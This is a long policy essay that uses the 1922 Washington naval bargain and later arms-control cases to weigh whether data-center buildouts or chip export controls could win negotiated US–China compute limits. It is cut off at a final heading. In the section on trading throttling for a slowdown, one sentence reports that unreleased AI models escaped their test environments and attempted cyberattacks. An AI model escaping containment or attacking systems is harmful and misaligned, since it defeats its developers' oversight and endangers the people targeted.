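# AI compute buildouts as leverage for negotiated compute limits

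## The naval bargain of 1921–22 and the question it raises for AI

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centers. A country's buildout is the construction of these data centers by its firms and government, including the chips and power supply. A buildout has an economic purpose, but it might also have a diplomatic one. A government could offer to stop building if a rival government stopped too, or if the rival accepted a ceiling on what both may own. In a naval precedent from the winter of 1921–22, the United States gave up most of a partly built battle fleet, and Britain and Japan accepted caps on their fleets.

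### The trade at Washington

The ships in question were capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which governments then measured naval power. Three countries had large programmes to build them in 1921. The American programme dated from 1916 and called for ten battleships and six battlecruisers, of which the yards had finished one battleship. A press cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1921) reported that February that the completed programme would make the American navy larger than Britain's. Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval treaties. Britain had ordered four very large ships but had not started building them. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the government formalised those orders a few weeks before the conference purely to have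 something to bargain with, and the Treasury had no intention of paying for the ships.

President Warren Harding called the conference under pressure from the Senate. The delegates expected speeches of welcome at the opening session on 12 November 1921. After Harding gave one, his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, read out a plan that named the ships each navy was to lose. The plan rested on four principles: the powers would abandon all capital-ship building, they would scrap some older ships, the existing strength of each navy would guide its allotment, and the tonnage of capital ships (their weight, measured by the water they displace) would be the measure of that strength (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). The powers would build no new capital ships for at least ten years, a pause that contemporaries called a naval holiday.

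| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to give up | 15 | 4 | 7, and plans for 8 more |
| Tonnage of the new ships when complete | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 (without the 8) |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 | 19 | 10 |
| Tonnage of the older ships | 227,740 | 411,375 | 159,828 |
| Total tonnage in Hughes's offer | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Capital ships left | 18 | 22 | 10 |
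| Ceiling in the final treaty, in tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

The American sacrifice was the largest of the three, and most of it consisted of unfinished ships. The Spectator (1921), printing the same American figures a week later, described the total as tonnage "actual and potential". By contrast, old ships made up seven tenths of what Britain was to lose. The lists add up to 70 ships, excluding the eight that Japan had only planned. The Spectator's summary gave a count of 66, which later histories repeat, but this apparently omits the four British ships.

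Turning the offer into a treaty took about three months of bargaining. Japan wanted a larger share than Hughes had proposed, but accepted his figure in return for two concessions. It kept the battleship *Mutsu*, the most advanced of the seven new ships on its list, and the United States and Britain agreed to a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. To balance the *Mutsu*, the United States could complete two of its unfinished battleships and Britain could build two new ones, with each country scrapping older ships as the new ones entered service. The naval terms were part of a wider settlement in which Britain and Japan gave up their alliance and nine powers signed a treaty on China.

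The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Five-Power Treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets the ceilings in the table, in the ratio 5:5:3, and allows France and Italy 175,000 tons each. (Several modern accounts instead give the figures in Hughes's proposal, 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan.) The ceilings applied as the powers replaced old ships with new. The fleets they started with, once the permitted new ships were complete, would total 558,950 tons for Britain, 525,850 for the United States and 301,320 for Japan. With a few named exceptions, no power could lay down a capital ship until ten years after Hughes's speech. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. Each navy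 had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make its condemned ships unfit for combat and eighteen months to finish disposing of them. The treaty was to run at least until the end of 1936.

According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, close to what Hughes had asked. Krepon calls the holiday a fiction because the rivals moved their competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. That criticism has some force for the naval race as a whole, but three governments still stopped building the most valued weapon of the day, two of them on terms the third had proposed.

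### Why an unfinished ship had a price

A bargaining chip is a programme that its owner offers to stop in exchange for a concession from a rival. Half-built battleships suited this role because they were further along than a plan but not yet finished weapons.

Hughes told the conference that the United States had already spent more than $330 million on its fifteen new ships, and that work on some of them was between 60 and over 80 per cent complete. That money could not be recovered whatever the conference decided, so spending it did not in itself give the Americans any hold over Britain or Japan. But it had made the fleet quicker and cheaper to finish, and a rival has reason to take a threat to finish a ship that is four-fifths paid for more seriously than a threat to build one that is still only a design. The remaining cost of the whole programme was still large, and the United States would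 save it by stopping. Giving up a completed ship would have saved nothing on construction. Japan's position seems consistent with this, since it agreed to give up ships that were further from completion but insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, which was already afloat.

The ships also had to matter to the rivals, and a rough calculation suggests how much they did. The eighteen ships that the treaty let the United States keep came to 500,650 tons. If the yards had finished the other fifteen, the total would have been about 1.12 million. Britain would have had about 750,000 tons with its four new ships and the twenty-two it kept, and Japan about 560,000 with its seven new ships and those it kept. Completing these programmes would therefore have left Britain with 67 per cent of American tonnage and Japan with 50 per cent, whereas the treaty ceilings gave them 100 and 60. The calculation favours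 the United States, since it assumes that Congress would have kept paying and leaves out eight further ships that Japan had planned. Even so, it shows that Hughes was offering to give up a superiority that the country had begun to buy but did not yet have.

In the study of bargaining, the no-deal outcome is what each side expects if talks fail, which here means that both keep building. Leverage is the ability to make a rival worse off without a deal than with one. A buildout therefore gives its owner leverage only to the extent that it worsens the rival's no-deal outcome, and only if the rival expects the owner to keep building. A programme that the rival can ignore, or match at little cost, gives its owner no leverage, however much it spent. The owner must also prefer a deal to its own no-deal outcome, or it has no reason to stop. The Americans in 1921 were unusual in that they were likely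 to win the race but still wanted to avoid it.

### Why the powers agreed

Accounts of the conference usually attribute its success to three conditions: the rivals were short of money, all could accept tonnage as a common measure, and Britain and Japan believed America could finish the shipbuilding program it had started. Historians dispute how much each condition mattered.

Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, acknowledge the pressure to economise but treat American power as the main factor. Leading figures in London and Tokyo had concluded that the United States would outbuild them, and Harding had told a friendly journalist, off the record, that he was ready for a race if the other powers refused to agree. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, give the most weight to money. Their account, written for the US Navy, includes the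 United States among the countries under strain, since its wartime boom had given way to a deep recession and voters wanted lower military spending. If Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships, as Krepon also holds, the threat to complete them was partly bluff, and American leverage is a weaker explanation for the treaty.

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, gives the most sceptical reading of the treaty's effect, arguing that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. Costlow cites Japan, whose navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought the country had no chance of building its planned fleet and wanted an occasion to drop the plan. On this view, the United States gave up ships in return for cuts that would have happened anyway.

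Yet Costlow also maintains that American shipbuilding capacity drew Britain and Japan to the table, and the two claims can be reconciled. Lack of money can explain why Japan was willing to stop building, but not why it accepted 60 per cent of American tonnage after declaring 70 per cent the least it could take. The naval authorities in Tokyo told Katō that if the talks broke down, a fiercer race would follow and Japan could not match the United States in numbers. The unfinished American ships therefore probably did more to set the terms of the halt than to bring it about. This matters for anyone hoping to repeat the manoeuvre, because a rival that has no wish to stop is harder to persuade than one that wants to stop on better terms.

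Another possibility is that the political climate mattered more than leverage. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, concludes from the interwar record that disarmament conferences are more successful when there is less antagonism between the nations attending. This rule fits the failures of the 1930s well, but it fits 1922 less well. Costlow notes that even while Japan negotiated, it was changing its official view of the United States from a hypothetical enemy to an inevitable one.

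Any single lesson from Washington deserves caution. In his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), the historian Ernest May traces how commentators have drawn lessons that suited their own decade. In the 1920s they praised Hughes's boldness. By the late 1930s they cited the treaty as wishful thinking, and early in the Cold War they cited it as proof that agreements need tight enforcement. Later, during talks on nuclear missiles, they took it as a warning that limits on one weapon encourage work on others.

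### From tonnage to chips

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on how much compute a country may own, add, or use for a stated purpose. A buildout would play a different role in each of these three kinds of agreement.

A limit on ownership would cap the stock of chips in a country, much as the 525,000-ton limit capped a fleet. A country above the cap would have to retire chips, and a country below it could keep building up to the cap. The buildout has bargaining value in such a deal if the cap is lower than the stock its owner would otherwise have reached.

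A limit on construction would cap what each party adds, whatever it already has. It is the counterpart of the ten-year holiday and the most direct form of the trade, because each side gives up construction itself. It favours whoever is ahead when it begins. It would also need a rule on replacement, because a ban on all new chips would shrink both sides' holdings as old chips failed. The naval treaty let a power replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion.

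The remaining kind of limit concerns use. Two governments might leave chips and construction alone and cap the computation that developers put into training new AI models, for instance by setting a maximum for any single training run. The same chips could still serve users of existing models. The 1922 treaty has no exact equivalent. The closest is its 35,000-ton maximum for a single ship, but a ship's displacement is fixed, while the operator of a data center can switch it from one task to another. A country could accept a limit on use without halting its buildout. Its unfinished data centers would then matter as a threat of what the rival will face if it refuses, rather than as something to give up in the deal.

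The question is whether a government could offer to leave data centers unfinished, as Hughes did with battleships, and so obtain a compute limit that its rival would otherwise have refused. The answer depends on whether the conditions of 1921 hold for AI. AI spending may or may not strain governments as battleship spending did. The parties would need to agree on a measure of compute and a ratio between their limits. The rival would have to believe that the government would finish the data centers without a deal and stop building them with one, but firms may own much of what the government is promising to halt, whereas Hughes was disposing of his own navy's ships. Any lead that the agreement froze would also have to keep enough of its value to be worth having.

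Hughes's plan limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers but set no limit on naval aircraft. The Americans explained in a note that a limit on aircraft was not practicable because builders could readily adapt certain commercial aircraft for naval use. Battleships had no civilian use, and nobody could convert a merchant fleet into them. AI chips are more like the aircraft than the battleships, because the same chips can train a model for an army or a bank.

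## The case that building more brings a rival to terms

Hughes had something to offer because the United States was building battleships on a scale that Britain and Japan could not afford to match. Some American officials and advocates similarly argue that China negotiates over AI because the United States is ahead, and that a longer lead would bring better terms.

### What its supporters claim

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a simple version of this argument on 14 May 2026, while President Donald Trump was meeting President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Bessent told CNBC that the two governments could hold useful discussions on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted that they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*,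 also reporting on the interview, quotes him as calling it "of utmost importance" to keep the lead and says he gave the lead as the reason Beijing is interested in guardrails.

Bessent hoped for something fairly modest in return, a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. He expected American practices and values to shape it, and he did not want it to stifle innovation. Neither report describes him proposing a ceiling on compute in either country. The two governments have stayed close to that agenda since. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a dialogue on testing methods and a channel for incident alerts, and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts a promise of "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November.

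Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI strategy and policy who now heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made a more explicit claim about leverage on the day of Bessent's interview. He wrote in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the first round of AI talks between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024, "produced nothing because there was no leverage", and that the United States had since gained some. As evidence, he cited a recent trip to China, where the people he met complained about American policies in the same order, starting with export controls on chips, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk.

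Other accounts of the Geneva meeting make Beall's explanation doubtful. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that Chinese delegates there rebuked the United States over "restrictions and pressure" on AI, so at least some of the pressure that Beall credits for China's present interest was already in place. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, instead points to mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists with other aims. Beall could reply that the pressure has grown, and the complaints he heard do suggest that the restrictions hurt. But a government can resent a restriction without being ready to make concessions to have it lifted. The complaints were also mostly about what China may buy or rent, and much less about what the United States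 is building.

Beall proposes what he calls a competition floor, below which the two governments would coordinate on a few dangers, namely the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over AI systems. Above it, the United States would accelerate as hard as it could and tighten its export controls. He asked for one sentence from the summit acknowledging shared risk, and for an official on each side with the authority to work on it. Leverage is only part of his case, since *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) also appeals to the danger that both countries face.

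The AI developer Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, took a similar position in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It argues that democracies need a lead to obtain favourable terms from authoritarian states, and expects talks with China on safety to go best when the American advantage in capabilities is large. Part of its reasoning is that in a close race, firms at home would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by restricting China's access to chips more tightly, stopping Chinese firms from copying American models and speeding up adoption in democracies.

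Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *the free world must prevail*, he claims that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If the race were close, he argues, no arms control agreement would hold, because either side could win outright by secretly starting a crash programme. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years and offer China a deal only once it is clear that they will win and China knows it cannot catch up. Under the deal, China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous systems in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

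Aschenbrenner does foresee the leader slowing down and "cashing in" part of its lead, for instance by delaying six months to make sure a system is safe. But the leader would do this for its own protection and ask nothing of its rival in exchange. The timing also differs from 1921, when Hughes made his offer before the United States had finished building its superiority. Aschenbrenner would have the leader finish first.

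None of these supporters proposes a cap on American compute, whereas at Washington Hughes offered to limit the American programme itself. Bessent and Beall treat the lead as giving the United States the standing to ask for cooperation on other matters while it continues to build. A lead may well have that effect, since a country that is behind has reason to want rules and to listen to whoever is ahead. But if the United States intends to keep building whether or not China agrees, the buildout makes China no worse off for refusing, and so gives no leverage under the definition used for the battleships. To use its lead to obtain a compute limit, the United States would have to be willing to stop building.

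### What a rival would pay to stop a buildout

An example with invented numbers can show when a willingness to stop building would be worth something. Two countries, A and B, compete for a strategic value of 100, split in proportion to their compute. A holds 5 units and B holds 3, so A's share is 62.5 and B's is 37.5. Without a deal, A will build up to 10 units and B to 4, which raises A's share to 71.4 and lowers B's to 28.6.

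Each new unit costs 1 for A and 2 for B. After paying for construction, A is left with 66.4 and B with 26.6. If they agree to freeze their holdings instead, neither pays anything, and A keeps 62.5 and B keeps 37.5. The freeze leaves A worse off by 3.9 and B better off by 10.9. A will not agree to a freeze without compensation, but any payment from B between 3.9 and 10.9 leaves both better off than building would.

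So far this supports the case for building. If A had no construction programme and stayed at 5 units while B added its one, B would hold 4 of the 9 units and have 42.4 after costs. That is more than the 37.5 it would get from a freeze, so it would reject the freeze. A's programme cuts B's no-deal outcome from 42.4 to 26.6, which gives B a reason to sign. A's threat to finish building is also credible, because A would have only 55.6 if it stopped alone while B went on building, and it does better by finishing.

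But the programme also changes what A wants. Without a programme, A would gladly accept a freeze, because it would have 62.5 instead of 55.6. Once A can reach 10 units, the same freeze is a sacrifice, so A wants compensation.

Under a freeze, B gains 10.9 and A loses 3.9. The joint gain of 7 equals what the two countries save on construction, 5 for A and 2 for B. The total strategic value stays at 100 whatever they build, so a freeze only moves some of it from A to B. The joint gain from stopping is therefore the savings on construction plus the value of any danger avoided, and a longer lead does not increase it.

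Aschenbrenner's assumption of a decisive advantage makes this clearer. Suppose that A would take the entire 100 by finishing. It would have 95 after costs, so a freeze would leave it 32.5 worse off. B would otherwise get nothing and lose the 2 it had spent, so a freeze would leave it 39.5 better off. The joint gain is still 7, but B must now compensate A with something worth about a third of everything at stake. It is hard to see what B could offer that is worth that much, or why A would accept it when it is close to winning. Aschenbrenner recommends making a deal after the victory, which avoids this problem, but by then A has no buildout left to trade.

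B could compensate A without money by retiring some of its existing compute. In the original example, giving up about half a unit would make the freeze as good for A as building, and B would still prefer the deal if it gave up less than about 1.2 units. Britain gave up old ships in much this way in 1922. B could also offer a concession on another issue, like the freeze on Pacific fortifications that Japan obtained.

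Whether a deal is possible depends heavily on what it costs to finish the units, or on what they earn:

| | A without a deal | B without a deal | Effect of a freeze on A | Effect of a freeze on B | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New units cost A 1 and B 2 | 66.4 | 26.6 | −3.9 | +10.9 | 7 |
| The same, but A has already paid four-fifths of its costs | 70.4 | 26.6 | −7.9 | +10.9 | 3 |
| Each new unit earns its builder a net 1 | 76.4 | 29.6 | −13.9 | +7.9 | −6 |

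The middle row resembles the most advanced American ships of 1921. A has 1 left to pay instead of 5, so B has even less reason to doubt that A will finish. But A also saves less by stopping, so its price for stopping doubles and the joint gain shrinks to 3. This is a general difficulty with using unfinished programmes as bargaining chips, because an owner who can finish cheaply has little reason to stop without payment.

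In the bottom row, the units pay for themselves. This row may be closer to the AI case, because data centers, unlike battleships, have customers. A loses 13.9 from a freeze and B gains only 7.9, so B cannot cover A's loss. Together they lose 6, so a deal is possible only if avoiding the danger of further building is worth more than 6 to the two countries combined. If avoiding it were worth 4 to each, the joint gain would be 2 and a deal would be possible, but A would still need a payment of at least 9.9. A would stop without a payment only if avoiding the danger were worth more than 13.9 to A alone.

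The leverage from building more also depends on the size of the existing lead. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions on China, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If A holds 11 units and B holds 1, B's share is only 8.3 out of 100. Doubling A's holdings would reduce B's share by only about 4 and, at 1 per unit, would cost A 11, so B would have little reason to fear the threat. If the units earned a profit, A would certainly build them, but then it would not want to stop. On these assumptions, building more gives the most leverage over a rival that is fairly close behind. The calculation would be different if small differences in compute decided the whole contest, as Aschenbrenner fears they might.

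### Cruisers, 1927–30

Governments have tried to use arms programmes as bargaining chips many times since 1922, beginning with cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships. The Five-Power Treaty limited the size of cruisers to 10,000 tons but not their number. American, British and Japanese delegates met in Geneva in June 1927 to agree on a limit but left in August without one, mainly because the Americans and the British disagreed about how many cruisers each needed and how heavily armed they should be. In February 1929 the US Congress authorised fifteen new cruisers and an aircraft carrier. In April 1930 the three powers signed a treaty in London that limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

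This order of events fits the view that building brings a rival to terms. The Americans had come to Geneva in a weak position. Jon Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, calculates that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States. The next conference succeeded after Congress had voted for more ships.

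But the governments had changed by then. Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and Ramsay MacDonald became British prime minister in June, and both wanted an agreement. The American threat to build was also weaker than the 1929 act suggests. Hoffman points out that Congress repeatedly delayed the few ships it approved in these years, and that Hoover requested no new ones during his term. Arms Control Wonk notes that Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London, faced the same domestic opposition to paying for ships as Hughes had. Stimson later blamed Congress and the president, rather than the treaty, for the shortage of new warships in the following years. Congress had also refused President Woodrow Wilson in 1919, when he asked it to double the battleship programme, largely to put pressure on Britain at the Versailles peace talks.

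The London terms suggest that built ships gave more leverage than planned ones. Japan, which had accepted 60 per cent of American strength in battleships, obtained 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, though it stayed at 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Japan had kept building these classes through the 1920s while Congress held the US Navy back. Hoffman still considers the treaty good for the United States because it stopped the Japanese from gaining further. But it mostly capped the fleets at their existing levels and brought no real reductions.

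### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The closest Cold War counterpart to Hughes's trade involved anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Presidents Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon each proposed an American system, and Nixon's was called Safeguard. By then the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Supporters told Congress that voting against missile defence would weaken the American negotiators, and the funding barely passed the Senate. In May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two ABM sites, and two years later they cut the limit to one.

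Many people took this as proof that bargaining chips work, but a veteran of the negotiations disagreed in *The bargaining chip theory*, a December 1982 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor. By his count, missile defence was the only chip the United States had traded away in a decade of talks, and he thought it no coincidence that the programme had also faced extraordinarily strong opposition in Congress and among the public. Critics had called it unworkable, provocative and open-ended in cost.

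The political scientist Richard Hayes had reached a similar judgement while the talks were still under way. In *EQUALITY + BARGAINING CHIPS = ARMS RACE* (Hayes, 1974), he writes that neither side gave up much in the exchange. Congress was unlikely to pay for a full system anyway. The Soviet Union agreed in return to stop adding missile launchers, but it apparently preferred testing a new generation of missiles to deploying more of the old ones. It also seems to have lost enthusiasm for its own missile defences by 1970. Hayes says much the same of the 1922 treaty, and Costlow later criticised that treaty on similar grounds.

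The sceptics probably go too far if they conclude that Safeguard had no influence on the Soviet Union. Congress nearly cancelled it, but Soviet planners could hardly have counted on cancellation. In terms of the worked example, opposition at home reduced what the United States would demand for giving up Safeguard without removing the threat. A good bargaining chip may need this combination of an owner half inclined to drop the programme and a rival that expects it to be finished. The combination must be difficult to arrange on purpose, particularly in a country that debates its budgets in public. It may also be short-lived, because Safeguard might never have been deployed if its supporters had not presented it as a bargaining chip.

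### Programmes that their owners kept

More often, a country decided to keep its bargaining chip. According to the veteran negotiator in The Christian Science Monitor, virtually every strategic weapon the Pentagon proposed during the SALT decade was a bargaining chip at some point, and the United States deployed all of them in large numbers except missile defence. One of his examples was the cruise missile, which began as something to trade. By 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles.

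Hayes's explanation is that no competent opponent will give anything for a programme that looks unwanted, so the owner has to make it look indispensable, with vigorous research and testing, steady progress and public speeches about why the country needs the weapon. Meanwhile, the owner spends money on the programme, officers and engineers build careers on it, and some of the people who hear the speeches come to believe them. As a result, the owner may no longer want to give up the programme by the time the rival is ready to trade.

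His main example is the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), a device that lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets. The United States kept developing MIRVs during the SALT talks, and once it had tested them, the Soviet Union would not accept a ban. The two sides checked compliance with satellites and similar means, which could detect a test but not the number of warheads on a deployed missile. After the American tests, the Soviet Union could no longer be sure that a ban would keep the new warheads off American missiles.

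The negotiator's explanation is less charitable. He regarded the label "bargaining chip" as the surest sign of a weapon in trouble, because supporters used it when the military case was weak. In 1982 they were using it for the MX, a large new land-based missile, and he doubted that the Reagan administration would trade the MX away if Congress paid for it. On his account, the government never intended to trade such weapons, whereas Hayes thinks the intention might have been sincere and then faded. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to trade data centers. Fixing the terms early, before contractors and local officials came to depend on the project, could protect a sincere government against a change of mind, but it would not constrain a government that only wanted the money for construction.

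Hayes adds that bargaining chips tend to produce more bargaining chips. A country that insists on equality cannot give up a real programme in return for the cancellation of a doubtful one, so it prepares a doubtful programme of its own. The negotiators then trade the doubtful programmes against each other, and any left out of the agreement go ahead as additional weapons. Britain's four battleship orders on the eve of the Washington conference look like an early case. B in the worked example would likewise have a reason to begin extra units it did not want, so that it could offer to stop them. Hayes preferred to start with small public reductions and challenge the other side to match them.

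### The missiles of 1979

The strongest case for the other side came thirteen years after Hayes wrote. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station 572 new American ballistic and ground-launched cruise missiles in western Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate over the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile that could already reach their cities. President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1981 to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its missiles of this type. Soviet negotiators refused, then walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived. They returned to talks in 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

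Supporters of the deployment credit the American missiles, because the Soviet Union accepted in 1987 roughly what it had rejected in 1981, and the main change in the military balance was that the missiles were now in place. Sceptics credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, wanted to reduce military spending, and in February 1987 dropped the Soviet demand that any agreement wait for limits on American space-based defences. The timing favours the sceptics, since the deployment brought only a walkout under Gorbachev's predecessors. But the terms are harder to explain without the missiles. Gorbachev had no obvious need to give up an entire class of weapons just to save money, and in return he got the removal of missiles that could strike Soviet territory within minutes. The unfinished American battleships seem to have shaped the terms of the 1922 naval treaty in a similar way.

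The treaty also makes the cruise missile a more complicated example, because the United States gave up the ground-launched version but kept those it fired from aircraft, ships and submarines.

NATO had two advantages that supporters of an AI lead lack. Its missiles earned no income and caused mass protests in the countries that agreed to host them, so the allies had good reason to prefer a Europe where neither side had such missiles. The allies had also said from the beginning what the Soviet Union would have to do to prevent the deployment. To use data centers this way, a government would have to announce which Chinese concession would make it stop building them, and Bessent, Beall, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner have not named one.

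## The case that withholding chips is the stronger lever

A government that refuses to stop building its own data centers may still have something to trade. Chinese AI developers rely partly on chips that American companies design, and they rent many of those chips in data centers outside China. The United States can restrict both the sales and the rentals. Throttling means slowing a rival's AI development by withholding chips, chipmaking tools or rented compute.

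### Trading throttling for a slowdown

In September 2026, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced models. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and should use the threat to get a deal in which both countries slow down and China avoids the throttling. Their aim is cooperation, and in 2025 they had argued in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that both countries would do best by backing a single laboratory together.

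Some evidence supports their premise about China. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites a Stanford University index in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. A country that is catching up has little reason to agree to a freeze. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, warned that the United States could use the language of arms control to "entrench existing technological disparities in international rules". It also accepted the principle of reciprocal constraints, so it was objecting to one-sided limits.

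Threatening to withhold chips might make China more willing to accept a deal by making refusal worse. At present, China can refuse and keep closing the gap. If refusing meant losing a large part of its compute, the same deal would look better. But the threat does not answer the objection to permanent second place, because losing compute would put China further behind. The agreement would probably have to leave China a way to catch up, for instance by relaxing chip controls as both countries slowed down.

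### What Hughes could not threaten

Hughes had no control over British or Japanese shipyards, so if Britain and Japan refused limits, he could put them at a disadvantage only by letting American yards keep building. The United States now has some control over how fast its rival builds compute.

This makes the threat cheaper to carry out. Finishing the battleships would have required years of funding from a reluctant Congress. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, simply by writing to the company. The cost is mostly lost sales, which may be small while other buyers want the chips. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls under President Joe Biden, makes this point in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026).

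However, Goldstein and Salib's deal requires the United States to become more willing to slow down, and throttling does nothing to bring that about. It may even make the United States less willing. In the worked example of countries A and B, cutting B's compute would lead A to demand more in return for stopping, just as A's own building programme did. A president who had just lengthened the American lead might see less need for an agreement.

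### What China gets from abroad

The strength of the threat depends on how much China would lose. The House Select Committee on China argues in a report that Chinese firms cannot make the most advanced AI chips at the scale or quality they need because they lack the best manufacturing equipment. The committee connects this weakness to their reliance on foreign cloud compute, and complains that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the United States from using its full leverage. Estevez similarly judged in January 2026 that Chinese chips were a couple of generations behind, and attributed the gap to the controls on chipmaking tools.

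ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that compute rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's total in November 2026. The share rises to a third for compute that could train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls the figures illustrative, and they depend heavily on the model used to estimate them. In April, it put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third.

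Other evidence points to heavy use of foreign chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories could only have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, the Chinese firm Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

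The rented supply is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI tracks overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94 per cent of it is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Officials can watch three large sites more easily than hundreds of small ones, although the figure leaves out any sites Epoch has not found.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026. By ChinaTalk's account, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. The rule has three main parts:

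| Activity | What the rule requires | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying chips to a data center abroad that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 760 H100s | A licence | Data centers inside the United States; compute used only for commercial recommender systems |
| Shipping advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence | Buyers with headquarters in the United States, if the exporter reports the shipments monthly |
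| Making advanced chips for Chinese designers at foreign factories | A licence, in place of the manufacturer's own certification | Officials have not made clear who will receive licences |

The limit of 760 H100s applies to any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese and to intermediaries that knowingly serve one. It covers Blackwell chips and the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Officials will treat a data center operator as a possible violator if it does not answer questions about its customers. Existing providers must obtain licences within ninety days or risk losing future supplies. The bureau expects about a hundred more applications a year and will decide them case by case, but it has published no criteria.

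A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects officials to close this gap, and analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* doubt that large American cloud companies would risk serving Chinese competitors. The exception for recommender systems, the software that ranks and suggests content, could matter more. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one technology firm with a popular short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this firm to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could plausibly describe some of its computing as recommendation, and an official would have to establish what the chips were doing.

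The department is also claiming a power it once thought it lacked. Fedasiuk recalls that it considered licensing computing services in the mid-2000s, but its legal office decided it had no authority to do so. He considers the new rule a major step but thinks its effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk also raises concerns about enforcement, since chips already reach Chinese firms through intermediaries that look harmless.

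### How much delay the rule could cause

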